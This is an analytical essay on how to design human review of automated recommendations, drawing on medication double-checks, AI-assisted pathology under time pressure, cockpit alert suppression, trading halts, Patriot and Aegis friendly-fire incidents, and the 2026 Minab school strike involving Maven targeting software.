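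Letting the second reviewer see the first reviewer's decision raises s further. A pharmacist who opens an order that a doctor has already approved has two reasons to believe it, the software's recommendation and the doctor's signature. But the doctor may have signed because of the recommendation, so the signature may not be independent evidence that the order is right. Each reviewer may also take less care because the other is checking too.

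Adding a second reviewer also stops more correct recommendations. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct recommendations, and either can stop one, the pair will stop almost 10%. When the reviewers disagree, someone has to settle it, which takes more time.

Hospitals have used double-checks for decades, usually having two nurses check a medicine before one of them gives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that this reduces errors compared with a single check. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

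*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) is an observational study of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses did one for more than 93% of them. But only 36 of the checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the calculated dose.

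For doses that required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses carried one out, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. When the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. These nurses may have asked for a check when they had a real doubt, which would make the second person more attentive. They may also have been more careful in general, since nobody assigned the checks at random.

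The study is therefore good evidence against the double-check as hospitals usually practise it. It can't show whether an independent check works, because nurses almost never did one. The usual double-check also takes a lot of time, an average of 6.4 minutes per dose, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. At the invented hospital, where an average uncaught error takes up 100 staff-hours, it would have to prevent about one such error in every 940 doses to save as much time as it takes.

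Software can help reviewers judge independently by hiding the first reviewer's decision until the second has entered one, and by hiding the recommendation from one of them. For a chemotherapy order, the pharmacist would calculate the dose from the patient's weight and blood results without seeing the software's figure or the doctor's, and the software would compare the three. One of the reviewers should also confirm the weight from another source, because a wrong weight could make all three figures wrong.

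The hospital should choose a second reviewer who knows different things from the first. A pharmacist may recognize a drug interaction that two doctors would miss, and a nurse who has spent the morning with a child may have noticed a rash. This difference in knowledge matters more than the number of signatures, even where the law requires two people, as the European Union does for some uses of biometric identification. To estimate how often the second reviewer would miss the same errors as the first, the hospital can add known errors to a set of test cases and count how many both miss. If the second reviewer misses most of what the first missed, the hospital would do better to use that person's time on other patients.

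## Keeping checks in place when decisions are fast

An independent second check of a chemotherapy dose takes several minutes, which a hospital can usually spare. High-tempo settings often lack that time, either because delay causes harm or because decisions arrive faster than people can examine them fully. These two problems need different remedies. When a child stops breathing, the doctor has seconds to choose a dose, and more colleagues in the room won't give her more time, so she needs checks that someone finished before the emergency. When 1,000 benefit claims arrive in a week, each can wait an hour, but the reviewers may not get through them all. More staff or fewer claims would solve that problem.

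### Reliance under a countdown

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need a minimum share to work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to do this for 20 images. The experts first worked alone. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds each for half of the images and no time limit for the rest. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the others.

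| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct answers overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Reliance on the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |

One kind of DNA sequencing requires at least 25%, and an answer counted as correct if it was on the same side of that threshold as the true figure. The measure of reliance runs from 0, when the expert ignores the AI, to 1, when she adopts its figure. If she first said 20%, the AI's figure was 40% and she settled on 30%, her reliance was 0.5.

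Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer, but the experts' estimates moved closer to the AI's figure. The overturned answers also missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 such cases in each condition and widely varying errors, that difference could easily be chance. The rise in reliance was statistically significant, but the measure counts any change between the two rounds as reliance, and hurried estimates are probably less consistent. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much the estimates vary on their own.

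On average, the advice helped and made up for the lost time. These figures suggest that a hospital would get worse estimates if it switched the AI off during busy periods. But when experts crossed the 25% line to side with the AI, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 38 of 67 cases. A tool can therefore improve the average estimate while making the decision that depends on it slightly worse.

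Rosbach and colleagues point out that a pathologist's time pressure normally comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. Some earlier studies also found more reliance under time pressure, while others found less. The experiment is reasonable evidence about a single hurried decision, but it can't show how a reviewer makes decisions six hours into a long queue.

### How much time a queue leaves

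Suppose ten reviewers, each working 36 hours a week, share 1,000 benefit claims a week on which software has made a recommendation. Together they have 360 hours, or 21.6 minutes per claim. If the software flags 50 claims and each gets three hours, the flagged claims take 150 hours, leaving about 13 minutes for each of the other 950.

| Workload | Time for flagged claims | Time left for each other claim |
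|---|---|---|
| 1,000 claims, none flagged | None | 21.6 minutes |
| 1,000 claims, 50 flagged | 150 hours | 13.3 minutes |
| The same, with a second three-hour review of flagged claims | 300 hours | 3.8 minutes |
| 2,000 claims, 100 flagged | 300 hours | 1.9 minutes |
| The same, with a second three-hour review of flagged claims | 600 hours | None |

Doubling the workload cuts the time for an ordinary claim by 86%, because reviewers first spend three hours on each flagged claim. The organisation could still report that a person had reviewed every claim and spent three hours on each flagged one. In the last row, the flagged claims alone need more time than the reviewers have.

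An organisation can use the same figures to find the workload at which it should act. If an ordinary claim needs at least ten minutes and 5% of claims are flagged, the average claim needs

0.05 × 180 + 0.95 × 10 = 18.5 minutes

The ten reviewers can therefore handle about 1,170 claims a week, only 17% more than they have now. Above that number, the organisation has to add reviewers, shorten the three-hour reviews or accept fewer claims.

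The real limit is lower, because claims don't arrive evenly. For one reviewer with random arrivals and varying review times, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to decision as

S / (1 − u)

where S is the average length of a review and u is the share of the reviewer's time that is busy. With 20-minute reviews, a claim takes 100 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 400 minutes if she is busy 95% of the time. Ten reviewers who share a queue get through it much faster, but their delays also rise steeply as they approach full capacity. Some idle time is therefore necessary if reviewers are to avoid rushing when many claims arrive at once.

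The software that sorts the queue also determines whether an error gets three hours of attention or 13 minutes. In *The Triage Trap*, an opinion article, US Army Reserve officer Talbert (2026) warns that military software can filter out options before a commander knows they existed. In the claims office, a reviewer still sees wrong recommendations that the software fails to flag, but she has little time to find the errors. The office could add five randomly chosen unflagged claims to the three-hour group each week. This would cut the time for the others from 13.3 to 12.4 minutes and let the office learn what the flags miss. Military reviewers face the same trade-off, as in the compressed target review before the strike at Minab.

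### Doing the checks early

Staff can do some of the checks for an urgent decision in advance. When a sick child arrives, a nurse can weigh them and confirm any allergies, and the software can calculate doses of the emergency drugs for a pharmacist to check. If the child later stops breathing, the doctor uses a dose that the pharmacist has already checked. Most of these children will never need the drugs, so staff spend time on many checks that are never used.

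The checked values can also go out of date, so the software should refresh whatever may have changed. A child's weight will be the same two hours later, but a colleague may have given another dose of a sedative. Rechecking only the recent doses is much faster than repeating every check, but it relies on a correct guess about what stays the same. If staff have moved another child into the bed, the prepared weight is wrong, so the software should also recheck the patient's identity.

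The designer then has to decide which problems still justify an interruption. Talbert would keep friction for irreversible decisions such as deliberate strikes, and relax it in missile defence, where seconds can determine who survives. He accepts that even well-placed friction has drawbacks. For example, having one person find a target and another authorize the attack takes more staff and adds delay. Reserving interruptions for irreversible acts lets more small errors through, so the software has to make those errors easy to find and undo.

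### Cockpit warnings during take-off

Airliners combine early checks with very few interruptions. During take-off, a jet reaches a speed beyond which the pilots can no longer safely stop on the runway. Rejecting a take-off close to that speed is already dangerous, and a warning about a minor fault could prompt the pilots to do it. Section 25.1322 of the US certification rules for airliners requires designers to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. On the Airbus A320, the warning system holds back many less urgent alerts from about 80 knots until the aircraft reaches 1,500 feet, but it still warns the pilots of an engine fire.

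Pilots learn about a minor fault slightly later, but they can rarely do anything useful about it during those seconds. The A320 displays "T.O. INHIBIT" while it holds alerts back, so pilots know that the absence of alerts does not mean everything works. Hospital software that holds back minor flags during a resuscitation could show a similar message, then present the flags once the patient is stable.

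Suppression is safer because the pilots have already checked the aircraft. Before take-off on an A320, they press a button that tests whether the flaps and other controls are in the right position. Early checks can also fail. In Madrid in 2008, the crew of a Spanair MD-82 tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, which give a wing extra lift at low speed. They had missed the mistake when running their checklists, the aircraft's configuration warning did not sound, and 154 people died. A crew that relies on a warning system needs to test it before each flight.

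The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows what can happen when alerts aren't filtered enough. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot disconnected. Kahn and colleagues report that the flurry of alerts made it extremely difficult for the pilots to recognize what was happening, even though one of them correctly warned of a stall.

Some limits need no attention from the user. Airbus aircraft have hard limits that stop a pilot's commands from taking the aircraft outside its safe range of flight, while Boeing uses soft limits that the pilot can override. A hard limit acts instantly, so it suits emergencies in which the pilot has no time to read a warning. But the pilot can't exceed it, even in a situation the designers didn't foresee. Kahn and colleagues found good safety records under both approaches, and argue that accidents become more likely when a manufacturer departs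 from its approach without telling pilots clearly.

### When nobody answers

Software that asks a person to approve an action needs a default for when no one replies. It fails closed if it blocks the action, and fails open if it lets the action go ahead. Failing closed can still be fatal. If a pharmacist doesn't answer a question about an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, blocking the order leaves the patient untreated.

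The threshold for a hard stop, D / (L + D), applies here too. L is still the loss from a wrong action, but D is now the harm from not taking a correct action in time. The software should fail closed when the chance that the action is wrong exceeds this threshold.

Suppose that a missed antibiotic wastes 300 staff-hours and a wrong one wastes 100. The software should then release a flagged order unless at least 75% (300/400) of such orders are wrong. For chemotherapy, a day's delay might waste five staff-hours and a wrong dose 1,000, so the software should hold a flagged order unless fewer than about 0.5% of such orders are wrong.

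A partial default is often better than releasing or holding the whole order. The software could release the first dose of the antibiotic and hold the rest until the pharmacist replies. The hospital should choose the default before an emergency and show it to the people involved, with a message such as "If no pharmacist answers by 14:20, the first dose will go ahead." Otherwise the doctor may think nothing will happen while the pharmacist assumes someone else has dealt with it.

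A default meant for rare cases can become the normal way of deciding. If the claims office doubles its workload and its software approves any claim that nobody has opened within two days, the software will soon be approving many claims without human review. The office should track the share of claims approved this way. If it rises from 1% to 10%, the reviewers are overloaded, and the office should slow the intake. Slowing the intake also harms people whose claims are left waiting outside the queue, so the office should still check those claims for urgent cases.

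### Trading halts and order limits

US stock exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. If the fall reaches 20% at any time, the exchanges stop trading for the rest of the day. The 7% halt happened four times in March 2020. A halt gives traders time to correct faulty orders and find out why prices are falling.

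A trading halt also prevents people from selling when they most want to, and traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when the market fell 5% and a closure for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. On the fourth trading day, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the system. Share prices were already falling, so this doesn't prove that the halts caused the selling. But because the limits were only two percentage points apart, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly before the market closed for the day.

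Automatic order limits apply to individual firms and add almost no delay. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that stop orders before they reach an exchange if they exceed preset credit limits or appear to be mistakes. The controls block these orders instead of only issuing a warning, because a faulty program can place thousands of orders before anyone reads one.

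On 1 August 2012, software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. The SEC later found that, before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the underlying error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. A limit on the firm's total position could have stopped the trading within minutes. Limits on single orders would have let much of it through, and Citigroup's blocks had the same weakness in 2022.

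### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that can identify and shoot down incoming missiles. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the operators' screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The operators had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query to the aircraft's identification system, received no reply and fired.

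The operators reacted quickly, engaged early and trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarizes a US investigation that found they had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. Yet the Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The software could have shown them the last moment at which they could safely fire, and kept updating the classification until then. But waiting would have left them less time to fire again if the first missile missed.

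Most of what went wrong could have been put right before that minute began:

- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that the cockpit did not display. There was no firm evidence that it had answered a query at any point in the mission.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. If the aircraft's system had lost power, as the inquiry thought most likely, this mode might have failed as well.
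- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the aircraft around them.
- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq.

A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault with the Tornado, but the lack of a report did not show that the aircraft's identification system worked. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete a two-way identification check after take-off. The check takes a little time on every flight, when there is time to spare, and gives crews a reply so they don't have to assume the system works.

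The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot's whole record in the invasion. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. They also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, in which three people died. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or roughly 20,000 for each such incident. That error rate was too high with so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, although it would be excellent for most software.

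The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Whether the system fires by default should also depend on the kind of threat. All nine real attacks in the board's count were by ballistic missiles, and its summary lists none by an anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile alarm was therefore much more likely to be false than a ballistic missile alarm, and the argument for firing on it without further evidence was weaker.

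### The Aegis comparison

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships in a similar way. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems' modes, which differ mainly in what happens if the operator does nothing.

| Operator's role | Patriot mode | Aegis mode | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engages targets that the software has identified | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM | No missile fires |
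| Can halt an engagement that the software has started | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special | The missile fires |

The two services used these similar modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics said training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each radar contact, and a 1991 training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty. The manual told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time ran out and the contact still had not replied, the manual required crews to assume it was an enemy.

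Putting a person in charge of firing doesn't by itself provide a check. In some of the Patriot incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong target. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, along with changes to software, displays and training. Without those changes, an operator who has the authority to refuse may have no evidence for doing so.

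The Navy's practice has also failed. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian ships, reported that it was descending. If the crew had trusted the software more, the passengers could have survived.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one, whose crew ejected and survived. The ship's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification system was not working and the sailors on watch did not know it. The Navy found related software problems on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting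 faults in the Aegis combat system. Its investigators still judged the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", given all the information available to him.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group's watch officer gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, even though a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us". The ship had fired both missiles within about a minute. A person's power to halt an action is a weak safeguard if the action finishes before anyone is likely to use it.

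These cases can't show which service's practice is safer, because the systems faced different threats and nobody has published how many correct decisions each crew made. In both the Tornado and the Gettysburg shootdowns, a missing reply counted as evidence of an enemy when the identification equipment had failed. A designer can make that mistake less likely by showing the equipment's condition beside its result. For the Tornado, the screen might have read "No reply. This aircraft has not answered any query today." On the Gettysburg, it might have read "No reply. Ship's identification system faulty." An operator with only a minute to decide can still read either message in a few seconds.

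## Checks in AI-assisted military targeting

Air-defence crews may have only a minute to judge an aircraft. Planners who choose fixed targets, such as bases and bridges, usually have far longer because those targets don't move. But on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab during an American attack on the naval base next door. The base belonged to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the school building had once been part of it.

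Counts of the dead in the Iranian school strike range from at least 156 to 182. *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (WBOI, 2026) cites the investigative outlet Drop Site News, which counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

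Most of what we know about the decision comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists. The Pentagon had nearly finished its investigation by mid-October but planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, notes that the US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility. However, the admiral who heads US Central Command, which ran the campaign, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

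### How the school stayed on the target list

The error began with an outdated record. The school and the base shared a compound in 2013, and by 2016 a fence separated them. The New York Times (2026) also found from satellite images that the watchtowers near the building were gone, the school had three public entrances, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the military's main target database, still coded the building as a military target when it sent the record to Central Command.

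An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the target database. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, staff reviewed the building several times but did not update the database. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

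Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarizes a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform included alerts to re-verify old information, and that commanders disregarded them to move quickly. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, so they had not rechecked many of the fixed ones.

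A Bulgarian account of the same report, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a senior officer had to approve a flagged site before it could be added to the strike list. By this account, the alert was a hard stop, because the analyst couldn't override it alone. But the officers who could approve a flagged site were also in a hurry to fill the list.

US targeting doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone started the process for these targets.

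The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's account of the investigation, reports that diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving staff only days for final reviews and approval of more than 1,000 potential targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the Minab site and remained highly confident that it was military. Their reviews were not independent because everyone started from the same wrong record, so a lawyer who believed the building was a naval facility could apply the law correctly and still approve a strike on a school.

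According to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), human reviewers normally look over such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can send the site for computer-vision analysis, which compares satellite images in detail. The more sensitive check therefore runs only after a person becomes suspicious, and reviewers who believed the record had little reason to ask for it.

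Central Command had a team whose job was to reduce harm to civilians, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one. Bloomberg's sources said that no one on the team reviewed the Minab site. A larger team would have been looking for civilians, but it is impossible to know whether it would have found the school among so many targets.

### The dispute over Maven

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources on one map and helps staff choose and rank targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq supported by more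 than 2,000 staff. With a smaller staff, there are fewer people who might happen to know that a site has changed.

Albergotti's sources blame people for the strike. They argue that analysts failed to spot or record the changes over several years, and that the site came from a target list people had compiled over decades. They say AI could have helped because the school appeared in public information, including Iranian business listings. Albergotti's article was published in March, less than three weeks after the strike.

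Bloomberg's sources later attributed a larger role to software, saying investigators had found over-reliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Some military personnel had expected Maven to identify inconsistent or outdated information about targets. If they assumed the record was sound because Maven had not flagged it, they made an error of omission.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. It maintains that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence. That may accurately describe what the company agreed to build, but it doesn't settle whether users understood it. A line beside each target could have told them: "Classification last confirmed in 2013. Maven has not checked it." (The date is invented.)

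These accounts are largely compatible. People maintained the faulty record, software moved it quickly through the process, and users may have assumed the software had checked it. No published evidence shows that an AI system chose the school independently. Reviewers using a slower manual process could have made the same mistake if they had relied on the same record, though they would have had more time to discover it. The accounts disagree mainly about which failure mattered most, and the sources on each side may have institutions or products to protect.

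### What has changed since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

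Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. If an analyst sees a flag, recognizes a school and removes it from one strike list, another planner may put it on the next list unless someone also corrects the original record. The 2019 note failed in much the same way, because a correct observation stayed in a separate system. The designer should keep each flag open until the DIA has either changed the record or explained why the record is correct.

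### Whether a cross-check would have caught the error

Several different checks could have flagged the school, but each depends on a condition that a general promise to "flag anomalies" doesn't guarantee.

| Check | Likely result at Minab | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the record | Flag | The limit is shorter than the record's age |
| Notes in other intelligence tools | Flag | The software can match the note to the same building |
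| Change between two satellite images | Flag | The older image was taken before the wall went up |
| Civilian features in one recent image | Probable flag | The software recognizes a play area or school entrance |
| Public maps and business listings | Probable flag | The listed location is accurate enough |
| Another copy of the target record | No flag | None, because the copy has the same error |

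The military apparently already had an alert for old records, and it didn't prevent the strike. Such an alert is weak evidence that a particular target is wrong, because most bases stay where they are. When much of a strike list is more than ten years old, the alert also appears on many targets, so commanders can't use it to pick out the ones that are wrong.

Searching for the 2019 note would have produced a far more specific flag: "An analyst reported in 2019 that this building may no longer be military." Connecting the two systems would be the most direct fix for this error, but it would not flag a school that no analyst had noticed.

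Comparing satellite images can miss a change if both images were taken after it. The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old imagery, according to The Decoder. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the fence and the separate entrances had already existed for at least three years. Software that compared them with images from 2026 might have found little change, because it needed an image from when the site was still part of the base. The old imagery should also have shown the separation to anyone who examined it for signs of civilian use, so newer images alone might not have saved the school.

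Public sources could have supplied evidence from outside the military's own records. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth. Targeting experts have suggested an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. Livingstone reports that the school was less than 100 yards from the base. At such distances, a loose match would also flag real military buildings near schools. An enemy could also add false schools to public maps to protect its bases. These problems are reasons to have a person resolve the flag rather than to ignore public information.

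Nobody has published how often Maven's new checks raise false flags. Suppose ten of 1,000 planned targets have the wrong classification, and a check flags nine of them along with 5% of the correctly classified targets. It would raise about 59 flags, of which 15% would be right. If each flag took an analyst two hours to review, ten analysts would need about 12 hours. If the check instead flagged 30% of the correctly classified targets, it would raise 306 flags, only 3% of them right, and the same analysts would need about 61 hours. A hurried campaign has time for 12 hours of review but probably not for 61.

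Even the less precise check could justify postponing a strike. If hitting the wrong building does 100 times as much harm as delaying a strike on the right one, the rule for hard stops favours holding a flagged target when more than about 1% of flags are right. Delay can also do harm, because the enemy may move people or weapons out of a base, but planners could strike the unflagged targets first and hold the flagged ones until analysts had reviewed them. Analysts could start with old records of sites near homes, schools and hospitals, where a mistake would kill the most civilians, instead of ranking sites only by military threat.

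The required response to a Maven flag is also unknown. If a target can stay on the list while its flag is unanswered, or if a commander can clear 200 flags at once, the military could strike the next school even if the software flags it. A stronger rule would require, for each flagged target, a recent image, a written reason, and approval from someone who isn't responsible for completing the strike list. Commanders would be tempted to waive this rule because it would shorten the list on the first day.

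### Two experiments with military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* describes two experiments that tested a close replica of a military targeting decision-support system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. This complicates the usual fear that soldiers will follow whatever the software recommends. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

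A soldier who doesn't know how accurate the software is may be right to hesitate over a strike that would kill many bystanders, so such hesitation isn't necessarily algorithm aversion. Participants may also act more cautiously in an experiment than in a war, where commanders expect results.

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. At Minab, an explanation that cited the DIA's classification would have looked authoritative, while one that showed the date of that classification next to a recent image would have given the reviewer something to check.

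The second experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

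On the easier images, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to change their answer to follow wrong advice. They did so in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public, counting trials in which the advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

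Military training is one possible reason for the difference. Skill may be another, since people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing. The groups still differed after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice images measure skill only roughly. The groups also took the survey at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

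The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and treats this as algorithm aversion. These figures are probably far too high, because the paper counts people as following advice only if they switched their answer. Someone who was right from the start and received correct advice would seem to have rejected it. The totals fit this explanation. With 236 cadets, five easy images each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with advice, and the paper counts 516. Correct advice appeared in about half of them, or 258, and the paper counts 229 rejections. That would mean cadets who were good at the task rejected nearly nine-tenths of correct advice, which is hard to believe.

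Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told testing was still under way, while the public responded about equally to both descriptions. The cadets' response is encouraging for designers who want to show users how well a system performs. But the descriptions were unrelated to whether the advice was right in this experiment, so the result also shows how a favorable description of an unreliable system could mislead trained users.

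The experiment is also a poor model of Minab because the cadets had the aircraft in front of them and could see that the advice was wrong, whereas the reviewers at Central Command worked from a false record that colleagues had already accepted. And the experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, the kind Bloomberg's sources describe.

How much soldiers defer to software in a real war remains disputed. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes *Black Box Warfare* as citing reports that Israeli operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. Kahn and her co-authors think early reports of decisions within seconds are probably incorrect. They attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, training reviewers to be sceptical would not be enough, because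 the commanders' rules would still determine how many doubtful targets go forward.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia and Syria

Records of real strikes could show whether AI tools reduce civilian deaths, but the necessary information is secret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the civilian casualty monitoring group Airwars, examines US operations in Somalia. The military introduced the AI tool Maven there in December 2017, earlier than the public had known. Shabibi reports that civilian harm rose afterward and finds no evidence that Maven made strikes more accurate.

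The Intercept's title for the analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is correct about the timing but could lead readers to assume that AI caused the rise. The US loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and then carried out more strikes. Either change could have increased deaths without any contribution from software. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so nobody outside the government can compare those strikes with others from the same period.

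The analysis is more useful as a challenge to the claim by Maven's supporters that it makes targeting more precise. A fall in civilian deaths would have been some evidence for that claim, but deaths rose. The rise doesn't refute the claim, because deaths might have risen even more without Maven. To allow a comparison, the Pentagon would have to release the number of strikes, the kinds of target and the civilian deaths, both with and without Maven.

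Shabibi also describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two farm labourers and blew off the right arm of a third man, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

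The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection didn't establish who was inside. A tool that finds more vehicles can therefore increase the number of civilians at risk even if it identifies every vehicle correctly. The display could read "Vehicle detected. Occupants not identified."

### What US policy covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select or attack targets with varying degrees of human control. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets to a commander. They consider this exclusion a mistake because the software shapes which options a commander sees before deciding.

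Despite the exclusion, the laws of war still require commanders to distinguish military from civilian objects and to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows that the US failed to take all such precautions. Military lawyers also review target lists. But these duties apply to the people who approve a strike, and they don't specify what the software must check or how it must present an old record.

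Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend extending the directive to decision-support systems. They would make one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets. They would also require careful human review at every stage, logs that investigators can read, and legal reviews of the software. Naming one person would make it clear who had waived a warning. Reviews at every stage would have helped less at Minab, where several groups had already reviewed the site using the same false classification.

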